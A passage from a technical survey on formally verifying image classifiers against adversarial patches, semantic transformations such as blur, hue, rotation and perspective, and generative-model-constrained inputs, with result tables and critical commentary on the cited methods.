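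The new bound cannot replace the covering design. It proved none of the cases on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks when applied to the whole image with a single faulty pixel, although most were robust. Inside CoVerD, it sped up proofs on the hardest benchmarks by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07, with a limit of five hours per image on eight GPUs.

FocusBranch, the tool by Deng and colleagues, can compute a bound by specifying only one faulty pixel and letting the others be anywhere. For three faulty pixels, one such proof covers all 522,753 triples that contain the specified pixel. If the bound is too loose, the tool specifies a second faulty pixel, and so on. It can also require that some of the faulty pixels lie in a larger set, and split that set with a covering design. Before it starts, it samples cases of each kind to estimate which plan will be fastest.

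With a limit of 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch proved robustness to five faulty pixels, each free to take any value, in 641 of 740 cases on 11 small networks. CoVerD proved it in 100 cases and CoVerD's successor in 375. These cases exclude images for which an attack had already succeeded, so the rates measure the verifier's performance more than the networks' robustness. One adversarially trained network classified 100 images correctly. Attacks with at most five pixels had already succeeded on 43 of them, and FocusBranch proved robustness for 52 of the other 57. FocusBranch's advantage comes partly from processing cases in batches, which its competitors do not do. Deng and colleagues attribute the gain on convolutional networks mainly to batching.

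### Replacing the choice of position with a budget

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide the image into a fixed grid of small blocks. A patch attack may change $k$ blocks, each by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. An exact formulation needs a yes-or-no variable for every block. The group-lasso relaxation replaces these variables with one budget:

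$$\sum_{g} \|x'_g - x_g\|_2 \le k\varepsilon,$$

where $x_g$ contains the pixels of block $g$. The attack may now spread its budget over more blocks, so the set is larger, and a proof for it also covers the original set. For $k = 1$, the worst case of a linear function doesn't change at all, because spreading the budget is never better than spending it on the most sensitive block. A semidefinite relaxation handles the ReLUs. It introduces variables for the products of neuron values and requires their matrix to be positive semidefinite, which is weaker than requiring the products to be exact but much easier to solve.

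On MNIST images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, the group-lasso version changed the optimal value by 0.34% on average. It took less than 0.1 seconds, and the version with yes-or-no variables took up to 116 seconds. On full-size MNIST, the group-lasso version verified 91 of 100 images for an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, while earlier methods verified at most 70.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the earlier methods allowed changes across the whole image and so were trying to prove a much stronger property. A 28 × 28 image has only 196 blocks of four pixels, and an existing verifier could check them one at a time. The relaxation is more interesting at $k = 10$, where there are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ combinations of blocks. The rate on the same network fell to 80% there. For $k > 1$, the budget lets one block change by more than ε, and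 adding back the limit of ε per block would tighten the set while keeping it sound.

The fixed grid is a more serious limitation, as Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge. A 2 × 2 sticker can straddle four blocks, so a proof for one block does not cover it. Each proof also covers only one target class.

| Method | Permitted change | Network | Proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OccRob | 5 × 5 patch, ε = 0.05 | MNIST, fully connected, 600 ReLUs | 25 of 30 | 123 s |
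| OccRob | 5 × 5 patch, ε = 0.05 | Traffic signs, fully connected, 343 ReLUs | 12 of 21 | 124 s |
| CoVerD's successor | Any 5 pixels, any value | MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 neurons | 52 of 73 | 514 s |
| FocusBranch | Any 5 pixels, any value | Same network | 69 of 73 | 134 s |
| FocusBranch | Any 3 pixels, any value | CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4,852 neurons | 4 of 5 | 302 s |
| Group-lasso | One 4-pixel block, distance 0.1 | MNIST, two layers of 20 neurons | 91 of 100 | Under 0.1 s on 5 × 5 images |

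When a proof fails, it can be useful to know how many patch contents violate the property. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, find regions of patch contents that are provably safe at one given position and estimate what share of all contents these regions cover. Their experiments used patches from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels on 32 × 32 images, with a ten-minute time limit. A safe share of 99% gives little assurance against an attacker, who will look for the remaining 1%. The share is more informative for dirt, provided the calculation gives realistic patterns more weight than random colours.

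### Every image of a class

All of these results concern one image at a time. VHAGaR, the tool in Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, instead covers every possible input that the network assigns to a class $c$ with enough confidence. Here confidence means the margin. The tool looks for the smallest δ such that

$$\text{for all } x \text{ and all permitted patches:} \quad F_c(x) - \max_{j \ne c} F_j(x) \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = c,$$

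where $x'$ is $x$ with the patch added. Some threshold is unavoidable, because an input right next to the boundary between two classes will change its label after almost any perturbation.

Since $x$ is now unknown too, the solver needs two copies of the network, one for the clean image and one for the patched image. Pixels outside the patch are equal in both copies, and so are all neurons that depend only on those pixels. VHAGaR adds these equalities to the problem, which greatly reduces the search. An attack gives a lower bound on δ and the solver gives an upper bound, so a run that stops early still produces a valid range for δ.

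For a convolutional MNIST network with 550 neurons, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen let a black 5 × 5 square start at any of 25 positions near the centre. Averaged over pairs of classes, the threshold was 37% of the largest margin that any input can reach, and it took 3.3 minutes to compute. The most confident images in the dataset reached only about 30%, so on average the guarantee covers no real digit. With the square fixed in the top-left corner, the threshold was 9%, low enough for the guarantee to cover many real images. For a larger network with 2,077 neurons, the threshold with the square near the centre was about 38%, and the most confident images reached 42%.

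The thresholds are high partly because the property includes static and other inputs that no camera would produce. A high threshold may therefore only mean that some such input is fragile, though a low one is a very strong result.

### Restricting where the patch can be

An engineer concerned only with stickers on a sign can drop all other positions. If the sign fills a 20 × 20 square of the 32 × 32 image, a 5 × 5 patch has 256 possible positions inside it, compared with 784 in the whole image. Three faulty pixels within that square can be chosen in 10,586,800 ways, about a seventeenth of the number for the whole image. In OccRob, this restriction only requires narrower ranges for $a$ and $b$, though a round sign requires several rectangles or some extra positions at the corners. CoVerD's successor accepts a list of pixels that may change, and the group-lasso method can leave out blocks where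 a sticker can't be placed, such as the sky.

The proof then no longer covers a sticker that overlaps the sign's edge, a poster beside the sign or a branch in front of the pole. These omissions can matter even if the object is the most sensitive region. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen mapped the thresholds for images classified as 0, patches at the centre were the most harmful, but patches in the background could also change the classification. It is safer to include positions that overlap the sign's edge and to check the background separately.

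Dirt on the lens is different because it stays at the same place in the camera's picture while the scene moves. If the classifier receives the whole picture, photographs of dirty lenses can show which areas to include. If it receives a crop around each sign, the same speck can appear anywhere in the crop, so restricting the positions doesn't help for a single image. Lens dirt is also out of focus and looks like a soft, partly transparent spot, so a small patch with sharp edges misses much of the real variation wherever it is placed.

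### Masking the image at run time

Some defences also use many masks, but to hide parts of the image from the classifier. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classifies several copies of each image, each with a different rectangle hidden, then combines the answers. The rectangles are placed so that at least $k$ of them fully cover a patch of known size, wherever it is. For a 224 × 224 image, a 32 × 32 patch and hidden rectangles of 96 × 96, one rectangle can cover 64 patch positions in each direction. Four rectangles per direction are enough for $k = 1$, which makes 16 copies in total. For $k = 4$, the method needs 49 copies.

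The method needs no bounds on neurons. If a rectangle hides the whole patch, the masked copy is identical to the clean image masked in the same way, so the patch cannot affect the network's answer on that copy. The method therefore works with large networks such as vision transformers on ImageNet, which are much larger than those in the table above. An earlier defence, PatchCleanser, masks the image with two rectangles at a time, and its number of runs grows with the square of the number of rectangles. Lyu and colleagues need only one round of masking and report up to 13.4% higher certified accuracy.

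The defence's rule for combining the answers is harder to trust. If the answers differ and one class appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that class, on the assumption that the patch is hidden in those $k$ copies. But an attacker who can influence the answers on the other copies might make a wrong class appear exactly $k$ times and the right class $k+1$ times. The rule as described would then return the wrong class.

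Even with a sound rule, the guarantee applies to the new classifier, made up of the network, the masks and the vote. It does not show that the original network resists patches, and it no longer holds if the deployed system leaves out the extra runs. An engineer who can change the system and run the network dozens of times per image may prefer such a defence, but someone who has to assess a network as it stands needs a verifier.

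## Replacing pixel noise with parameterised transformations

OccRob's extra layers turn the position and colour of a patch into an image for the classifier. The same construction works for changes that affect every pixel. When a cloud passes or a camera shakes, the pixels change together, and one or two numbers can often describe the change. A prefix network computes the changed image from those numbers, and an ordinary verifier searches over the numbers instead of the pixels. Any counterexample is therefore an image that the transformation can produce.

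The four-pixel classifier has a margin of 0.6 and weights of 2, −1, 0.5 and −3. Every pixel starts at 0.5, so a shared brightness change δ can range from −0.5 to 0.5. Adding δ to all four pixels changes the margin by (2 − 1 + 0.5 − 3)δ = −1.5δ.

| Pixels that change | Margin under a shared change δ | Positive for | Certified radius for independent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.6 − 1.5δ | δ < 0.4 | 0.092 |
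| Object only | 0.6 + δ | every legal δ | 0.2 |
| Background only | 0.6 − 2.5δ | δ < 0.24 | 0.171 |

When only the object changes brightness, the margin never falls below 0.1. Independent changes to the same two pixels are safe only below 0.2, because they can darken pixel 1 while brightening pixel 2. A shared change moves both pixels in the same direction, so the two weights partly cancel.

For the object, the prefix network is one linear layer. Its input is δ, its weights are (1, 1, 0, 0), and its biases are the original pixel values. The query shrinks to a single input:

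```
(declare-network f_with_prefix
  (declare-input  D real [1,1])     ; the brightness change
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))    ; the margin

(assert (>= D[0,0] -0.5))
(assert (<= D[0,0] 0.5))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] 0.0))
```

The image now sits in the network file instead of the query, so each image needs its own file.

The prefix helps only if the verifier tracks the pixels' shared dependence on δ. Interval propagation loses this dependence after the first layer. It gives both object pixels the range [0, 1] and computes a lower bound of 0.6 − 3 · 0.5 = −0.9, the same as for independent changes. Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on δ through to the margin and finds the true minimum of 0.1.

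### Brightness, contrast and colour

A change of contrast multiplies each pixel, and a change of brightness adds to it. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, combine the two and clip the result to the legal range:

$$x'_i = \min\bigl(\max((1+c)\,x_i + b,\; 0),\; 1\bigr).$$

The original image is fixed, so $x_i$ is a constant weight on $c$, and the expression inside the clipping is a linear layer with two inputs, $c$ and $b$. Two ReLUs per pixel do the clipping, because limiting a number $z$ to the range from 0 to 1 equals $\max(0, z) - \max(0, z - 1)$. Clipping would have kept the Airbus brightness queries from producing pixels brighter than white.

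The tool in that work, Semantify-NN, also handles hue, saturation and lightness. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, here on a scale from 0 to 6. As the hue $h$ moves round the wheel, the red part of a colour stays at its maximum until 1, falls to its minimum at 2, stays there until 4 and is back at its maximum by 5. A sum of ReLUs draws this curve exactly:

$$1 - \max(0, h-1) + \max(0, h-2) + \max(0, h-4) - \max(0, h-5).$$

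Green and blue follow the same curve, shifted along the wheel. Mohapatra and colleagues measured how far each property could change before the proof failed, averaged over 200 images. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons, they found:

| Change | Box with a width per pixel | Prefix network | Prefix network, range split | Smallest change an attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
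| Hue, out of 360° | 1.7° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| Saturation, scale 0 to 1 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness, scale 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

The box used the smallest and largest value that each pixel could take under the change, so it was already better than a plain ε-ball. With the prefix network, the certified range was still at least 12 times as large. The experiments tested each image against one randomly chosen rival class, so the certified range could be smaller against all rivals.

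A large certified range for hue is not always desirable. One traffic-sign network's classifications stayed the same under hue changes of up to 139° on average, enough to turn a red sign green, so the network apparently makes little use of colour. That may be acceptable if the signs differ in shape and symbol, but someone has to decide whether a green "no entry" sign should still count as a "no entry" sign.

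The column with the split range shows the largest remaining gain. Splitting works so well because there is only one number to split. However, proofs fail and waste time if the pieces are too large, and the verifier runs far more often than necessary if they are too small. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, built VeeP to predict a good size for each piece from the pieces before it.

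VeeP starts with a few very small steps. For each one it records the lower bound on the margin and the length of range proved per second. It fits a curve to each quantity and takes the step predicted to make the fastest progress while keeping the margin positive. In an example with an ImageNet photograph and a target of 0.2 for brightness, the first steps were 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.0028. A wrong prediction wastes time but cannot make the result unsound, since a verifier still has to prove every piece of the range.

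With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP certified on average 96% of the longest certifiable range, in 29 minutes. Ordinary branch and bound reached 74% in 54 minutes, and splitting the range into equal pieces reached 73% in 62 minutes. The tests included residual networks for CIFAR-10 and AlexNet models for ImageNet, which are much larger than most networks in the previous two sections. VeeP can also handle brightness and contrast changing together, by covering a rectangle of parameter values with small squares. But the number of pieces grows quickly with each added parameter, so a range that needs 100 pieces for one parameter may need 10,000 for two and a million for three.

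### Blur and camera shake

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A small grid of numbers, called a kernel, holds the weights, and sliding the kernel across the image is a convolution. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, let the kernel move along a straight line, from one that leaves the image unchanged at $z = 0$ to the full blur at $z = 1$. For a camera that shakes diagonally, the 3 × 3 kernel is

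$$K(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} + z \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&\tfrac13\\0&-\tfrac23&0\\\tfrac13&0&0 \end{pmatrix} = B + zA.$$

A pixel of 0.9 with neighbours of 0.3 and 0.6 on this diagonal becomes 0.9 − 0.3z. At $z = 1$ it is 0.6, the average of the three. Every pixel changes along a straight line like this, because convolution is linear:

$$x * K(z) = x * B + z\,(x * A) = x + z\,(x * A).$$

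One ordinary convolution of the image with $A$ therefore gives all the weights of the prefix layer. The layer needs no ReLUs, and its only input is $z$.

Brückner and Lomuscio tested this on several benchmarks, including fully connected MNIST networks and an 11.7-million-parameter ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of proofs when $z$ could take any value from 0 to the stated strength. All the other queries ended in a counterexample.

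| Network | Kernel | Strength | Box blur | Sharpening | Shake, 0° | Shake, 45° | Shake, 90° | Shake, 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (45 queries) | 3 × 3 | 1 | 44 | 45 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 42 |
| MNIST (45 queries) | 9 × 9 | 1 | 9 | 43 | 26 | 16 | 36 | 13 |
| ResNet18 (50 queries) | 3 × 3 | 1 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 |
| ResNet18 (50 queries) | 9 × 9 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 45 |
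| ResNet18 (50 queries) | 9 × 9 | 1 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

The size and strength of the blur mattered more than the size of the network, but the angle also mattered. With the 9 × 9 kernel at full strength, 36 MNIST proofs succeeded for a shake at 90° and only 13 at 135°. Verifying an ε-ball would not reveal this weakness, and an engineer who knows how a camera is mounted can check whether shake at 135° ever occurs.

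They also reimplemented an older method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which lets each pixel take any value between the smallest and largest in its neighbourhood. A proof would cover every blur with a kernel the size of that neighbourhood, but the method proved nothing on any of the benchmarks, even with a 3 × 3 kernel. It lets pixels vary independently, as if each had its own blur, so the many counterexamples it found may not correspond to any blur of the whole image.

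Points partway along the straight line don't match shorter camera shakes. A 9 × 9 kernel at $z = 0.5$ mixes the sharp picture with the fully blurred one, which looks like a sharp picture with a faint smear, whereas a real shake of half the length would blur the picture completely over a shorter distance. An engineer can fix this by running one query from no blur to the 3 × 3 kernel, the next from the 3 × 3 kernel to the 5 × 5 kernel, and so on. For a horizontal or vertical shake, this chain reproduces every length in between exactly.

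*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues), presented at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026, describes a similar method called VeriS. For filters such as blur, VeriS encodes the change as the same straight line between the original and the filtered input. The paper calls VeriS the first framework for such properties, a claim that is hard to defend for blur. But VeriS goes further by covering heart recordings and spoken commands, and by handling time-warping, which shifts each part of a recording by a different amount.

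A warped recording takes its value at position $i$ from position $i + z c_i$ of the original, which usually lies between two samples. VeriS gives each original sample $j$ the weight $\max(0, 1 - |i + z c_i - j|)$, using two ReLUs for the absolute value and a third for the maximum. Each pair of positions therefore needs three ReLUs, or 48 million for 4,000 samples. An image of 224 × 224 pixels would need about 7.5 billion, unless the encoding leaves out pairs too far apart to interact.

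VeriS solved 4,289 of 5,508 problems (78%) by finding a proof or a counterexample, with a limit of 30 seconds for filters and 60 for warps. Only 64% of the problems ended in a proof. The image problems all concerned motion blur on three networks for colour photographs. With $z$ up to 0.1, VeriS found 523 proofs and 17 counterexamples. With $z$ up to 1, it found 202 proofs and 294 counterexamples, and timed out on 44 problems. Treating the pixels as independent again produced no proofs, even for the weakest blur.

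The verifiers solved none of the 1,944 warping problems until Duong and colleagues merged the linear steps and replaced the absolute values with ReLUs, which doesn't change the function that the prefix computes. The verifiers then solved 947. For a low-pass filter on recordings, α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the problems when it split the input range and 39% when it split neurons, so a tool's default splitting method is worth checking.

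### Rotation and perspective

Rotation moves pixels instead of mixing them with fixed weights. To find the new value at a position, a program rotates that position back into the original image and averages the four pixels around the point where it lands. As the angle grows, this point travels along an arc and crosses one pixel after another, so the value may rise and fall many times, which a single linear layer cannot represent.

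Mohapatra and colleagues put the rotation formula into the prefix network anyway. Without splitting the range of angles, they could certify a CIFAR-10 network for rotations of only 0.006° on average. Ordinary splitting would have taken about 40,000 pieces, so their verifier computes each neuron's range separately for 100 small pieces, merges the ranges and builds one set of linear bounds for all 100. With this method and intervals of 0.5°, the certified average rose to 14.8°, while a search over a grid of angles first found failures at 37.5° on average. For an MNIST network, the certified average was 46.2°, and the search first found failures at 51.4° on average.

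Some splitting is unavoidable even for a perfect classifier. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when linear bounds certify a set of images in one pass, they also certify every average of those images. Averaging a digit over many angles produces a blur that may look like a different digit.

The alternative is to leave the rotation out of the network and bound each pixel's value directly. Suppose a thin white line passes over a pixel as the camera turns. As the parameter $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the pixel's value is $1 - |2t - 1|$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. An interval gives only the range [0, 1]. One straight line above the curve and one below it do no better, since the best upper line is flat at 1. Two upper lines, $2t$ and $2 - 2t$, follow the curve exactly and halve the area between the bounds.

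*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng et al., 2024) computes piecewise-linear bounds for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. The method first fits lines that hold at sampled values of the transformation's parameter. These lines may be wrong between samples, so it then calculates the largest possible error and shifts the lines by that amount.

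Suppose the white line is sampled at $t$ = 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, where the pixel's values are 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. A flat upper bound at 0.8 is at or above all four samples but misses the peak between them. The curve never changes faster than 2 per unit of $t$, which is its Lipschitz constant. Every $t$ between 0.4 and 0.6 is within 0.1 of a sample, so the curve can exceed the bound by at most 0.2 there, and raising the bound to 1 makes it sound. If the possible error is too large, the method takes more samples where the curve might still be higher.

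Batten and colleagues report that this resolves up to 32% more cases than earlier approaches. The verifier has to accept linear constraints that link each pixel to the parameter. A tool that accepts only an independent range for each pixel loses most of the benefit. The bounds depend on the image and the transformation but not on the network, so the same bounds can be reused for several networks.

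A camera that tilts or moves also changes the perspective. For a flat object such as a road sign or a runway, a transformation called a homography describes the effect. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* extends the piecewise-linear method to it. When the camera turns sideways by an angle $\psi$, a pixel in column $u$ takes its value from column

$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\tan\!\left(\psi + \arctan\frac{u - x_c}{f}\right),$$

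where $x_c$ is the central column and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. (This is a shorter form of the paper's equation.) Each column corresponds to a viewing direction, and the turn adds $\psi$ to it. Because of the tangent, columns near the edge move further than those in the middle.

The paper improves the computation as well. For rotations of up to 5° on CIFAR-10, the average time to compute the bounds fell from 910 to 99 seconds per image. With 100 images from each dataset, these percentages received a certificate:

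| Camera motion | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The paper attributes the better results for roll and sideways motion to the fact that they are plain rotation and shearing, which are common in training data. Another, simpler reason is probably that equal angles are not equally severe, just as equal bounds on noise and brightness were not in the Airbus study. A handwritten digit has no camera, so the experiment had to choose a focal length, and the angles in the paper suggest one of about 1.5 times the image width. At that focal length, a pitch of 5° shifts an MNIST digit by almost four pixels, while a roll of 5° moves even the corners by less than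 two.

The zeros for traffic signs partly reflect timeouts rather than failures of the networks, since 178 queries timed out and remain undecided. Sliding the picture leaves an empty strip at the edge, which the benchmark fills with black. Filling the strip with a mirrored part of the image instead raised the certified share from 34% to 42% for CIFAR-10 with yaw of up to 2.5°, but made no difference for the traffic signs. If the original photograph is larger than the crop that the network receives, it's better to fill the strip with the missing pixels from the photograph.

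On a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, the method certified 16% of the images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. A movement of 10 cm should hardly change the picture at the distances of a landing approach, so the low figure may be partly due to a loose verifier. Even so, small rotations are routine in flight, and there is almost no proof that the network withstands them.

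Unlike the transformations above, snowfall has no formula, so researchers usually learn the change from data, as the next section describes. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the change in words and moves the network's internal representation of the image in the corresponding direction, so its certificates cover representations and not actual pictures.

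### Transforming only part of the image

A mask can limit any of these transformations to a region. If $T(x, \theta)$ is the fully transformed image, the masked version is

$$x' = m \odot T(x, \theta) + (1 - m) \odot x.$$

The output shows the transformed image where the mask is 1 and the original where it is 0. For brightness, contrast and blur, the mask only rescales the weights of the prefix layer, which adds no work for the verifier. Piecewise-linear bounds on a pixel need the same rescaling.

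The formula works less well for rotation and perspective. If a sign turns while its mask stays in place, the mask cuts off the corners that move outside it. The mask has to move with the sign, and someone then has to fill in the background the sign had hidden.

The shadow of a bridge on a road is a better case. A shadow removes a share of the light, so the transformation multiplies each pixel by $1 - s$ instead of subtracting a fixed amount. With $s = 0.5$, asphalt of 0.3 becomes 0.15 and a lane marking of 0.8 becomes 0.4. The marking remains more than twice as bright as the road, as it would in reality. The masked version is

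$$x'_i = x_i\,(1 - s\,m_i), \qquad 0 \le s \le s_{\max},$$

which again has a single input.

A binary mask creates a sharp line across the asphalt, where the brightness jumps from 0.3 to 0.15 between neighbouring pixels. A network that looks for lane markings or kerbs may react to this line, in which case the counterexample reflects the mask's edge more than the network's response to shadows. A graded mask spreads the change over several pixels. If the mask values across the boundary are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the brightness of the asphalt goes from 0.15 to 0.1875, 0.225, 0.2625 and 0.3, in steps of 0.0375.

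A graded mask still allowed pixel noise within its limits when each pixel could change independently. Here all the pixels share one $s$, so the transition stays smooth at every strength.

The right width for the transition depends on the scene. The sun is about half a degree across, so the edge of a shadow blurs over roughly one centimetre for each metre between the road and the object that casts it. A low wall casts a nearly sharp shadow, so a binary mask may be realistic there. The shadow also moves with the sun, and covering its different positions requires either a separate query for each one or an extra input that controls the mask.

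VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the verification tool NNV, correctly describes the bias field of an MRI scanner as smooth and multiplicative. Its sample code then sets separate lower and upper bounds for each pixel, which drops the smoothness constraint. A proof for all images within these bounds would still cover every smooth field that stays within them, but it is much harder to obtain than a proof for smooth fields alone.

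Encoding the smoothness takes only a few parameters. Let $r$ and $c$ be the row and column, both scaled to run from −1 to 1, and let

$$x'_{rc} = x_{rc}\,(1 + \theta_1 r + \theta_2 c).$$

This describes a drift from one side of the scan to the other. Three more terms, in $r^2$, $rc$ and $c^2$, allow the field to curve. There are still only five inputs, compared with 65,536 pixels in a 256 × 256 scan. Because the scan is fixed, this is again one linear layer. The black background stays black because multiplication leaves zero unchanged. Brückner and Lomuscio credit Henriksen and colleagues with verifying bias fields using such extra layers in 2021.

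In the version with two parameters, the drift is strongest at a corner, where it reaches $|\theta_1| + |\theta_2|$. Four linear inequalities can keep this sum to at most 0.3, which limits the drift to 30%. Limiting each parameter to 0.15 would also keep the drift within 30%, but it would exclude a 30% drift that runs straight across the scan.

Current versions of NNV can express such a set without a prefix network. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define its basic set, the star set, as

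$$x = c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad P\alpha \le q.$$

For the bias field, $c$ is the original scan, $v_1$ is the scan multiplied by the row position, $v_2$ is the scan multiplied by the column position, and the inequalities limit the drift. A masked change in brightness needs only one such image, the mask itself.

### Adding noise to a transformation

A proof for a transformation covers only the images that the transformation produces. If the transformation has one parameter, these images form a curve in a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixels. Even slight noise moves an image off the curve, where the proof no longer applies.

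In the four-pixel example, if the object's brightness changes by up to 0.4, the margin is at least 0.2, so the brightness check succeeds. Independent noise of up to 0.05 on the original image lowers the margin by at most 6.5 · 0.05 = 0.325, which leaves at least 0.275, so the noise check also succeeds. If both occur, the object can darken to 0.1 and the noise can produce the image (0.05, 0.15, 0.45, 0.55), which has a margin of −0.125.

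To cover both, the prefix network takes the noise as additional inputs:

$$x' = T(x, \theta) + \eta, \qquad |\eta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

The transformations should be applied in the order they occur in a camera. Motion blurs the picture before the sensor adds noise, so blur comes first, then noise, and finally clipping to the legal range. In a star set, each noisy pixel adds one more image $v_i$ that is zero everywhere except at that pixel.

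The query then has hundreds or thousands of inputs again and loses much of its advantage. Splitting the range of θ still helps, but the verifier has to use its bounds and split neurons to handle the noise. This is less of a problem when ε is small. With brightness changes of up to 0.4, the four-pixel classifier tolerates noise of up to about 0.03, compared with 0.092 when the brightness is fixed.

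A query may need to allow a little pixel noise even when the engineer expects none from the sensor, because cameras usually round each pixel to one of 256 levels. The formulas for brightness and blur produce unrounded real numbers, and rounding moves each pixel by up to half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ε of that size covers the rounded images.

Rounding also makes it possible to check every image directly when there is only one parameter and the network receives the rounded image. As $z$ grows from 0 to 1 in a blur, each pixel passes through a limited number of levels, and the image changes only when some pixel reaches its next level. If each of 784 pixels changes level 16 times, there are at most 12,545 different images. Running the network on all of them takes seconds and gives a complete proof for the rounded images without a verifier. With several parameters or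 added noise, there are soon too many images to check this way.

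## Keeping inputs on the data distribution

A generative model $G$ can learn from examples what snow on a road sign looks like, or more broadly what a photograph looks like. It then serves as the prefix network for the classifier $f$, and its input is a latent point $z$, a list of numbers. A property $P$ that had to hold for all images,

$$\text{for all } x \in [0,1]^n: \; P(f(x)),$$

then only has to hold for all latent points in a bounded set $Z$:

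$$\text{for all } z \in Z: \; P(f(G(z))).$$

This matters most for global properties, which cover every possible input instead of the changes to one given image. For example, a clothing classifier might be required to score "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it answers "sneaker". Nearly all possible inputs look like static, so a verifier that searches them all usually returns a counterexample that looks like static too. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, checked a global property of digit classifiers and found no counterexample that looked close to the original data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a driving network from Audi and reported that experts reject such counterexamples, for instance because the images have no texture.

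### DFV step by step

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), turned the idea into a method called DFV, which works with existing tools:

1. Train a generative model $G$ on images like those the classifier will receive.
2. Join $G$ and the classifier into one network, whose input is $z$.
3. Rewrite the property so that each of the $d$ latent numbers lies between $-c$ and $c$. If the original property has a precondition on the image, apply it to $G(z)$.
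4. Run a verifier or an attack on the joined network.
5. If it returns a counterexample $z$, compute $G(z)$ to get the image.

DFV uses two kinds of generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that maps images to latent points and a decoder that maps latent points back to images. Training pushes the latent points towards a standard Gaussian distribution. DFV keeps only the decoder after training. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. GANs tend to produce sharper images than VAEs but cover less of the data.

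The study used seven tools (four attacks and three verifiers) and 93 generative models. The main experiment tested 20 global properties of a small classifier for FashionMNIST, a set of 28 × 28 clothing images. The generator had to be tiny for all the verifiers to accept it, so it had two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 neurons. Most of the verifiers could not handle the usual sigmoid function at the output, so the generator used a straight ramp from 0 to 1, built from ReLUs.

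To measure how realistic a counterexample was, Toledo and colleagues passed it through a separate, larger VAE 100 times and averaged the similarity between the image and its reconstructions. The median similarity was below 0.1 without the generator and above 0.6 with it. Counterexamples found without the generator look like noise or random blocks, while many of those found with it resemble boots, trousers or sandals.

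However, the counterexamples from DFV also tended to score higher than real test images. Toledo and colleagues take this as a sign that the counterexamples come from the data distribution, but generated images are hardly more realistic than photographs. The measure probably favours smooth images, which the VAE that generates the counterexamples tends to produce and the VAE used for scoring can easily reproduce.

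With the generator, the verifier nnenum proved 25 "problems", whereas the team had expected few or no proofs without it. There were only 20 properties and each tool ran five times on each, so the 25 must include repeated runs and may cover as few as five different properties.

Toledo and colleagues also argue that a counterexample that disappears after the generator is added was probably invalid. That would follow if the generator could produce every realistic image, but a decoder with 24 hidden neurons cannot come close to doing so. The counterexample may have disappeared because the generator cannot produce the kind of shoe on which the classifier fails.

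The verifiers did not scale to DroNet, a larger network with over 475,000 neurons that steers a drone from 200 × 200 images, so the team ran only an attack. Without a generator, the attack found violations of all 10 properties in all five runs. With a VAE it found 28 violations of six properties, and with a GAN it found nine violations of two. The network was the same each time, so the number of violations depends heavily on the generator. An engineer who tried only the GAN might conclude that the drone was much safer than if they had tried the VAE.

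### How much of the distribution the latent region holds

The bound $c$ determines how much of the generator's output the proof covers. Toledo and colleagues state that a ball of radius $c$ in latent space contains all points within $c$ standard deviations of the mean, and that $c = 5$ covers 99.99994% of the distribution. This percentage is correct for one latent dimension but not for many. In $d$ dimensions, the squared length of a Gaussian point is the sum of $d$ squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so in 100 dimensions a typical point has length about 10, far outside the ball.

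What DFV actually verifies is the cube around the ball, because the tools cannot take a round region as input. A cube holds a share

$$\Pr(|z_1| \le c)^d$$

of the Gaussian, which falls much more slowly:
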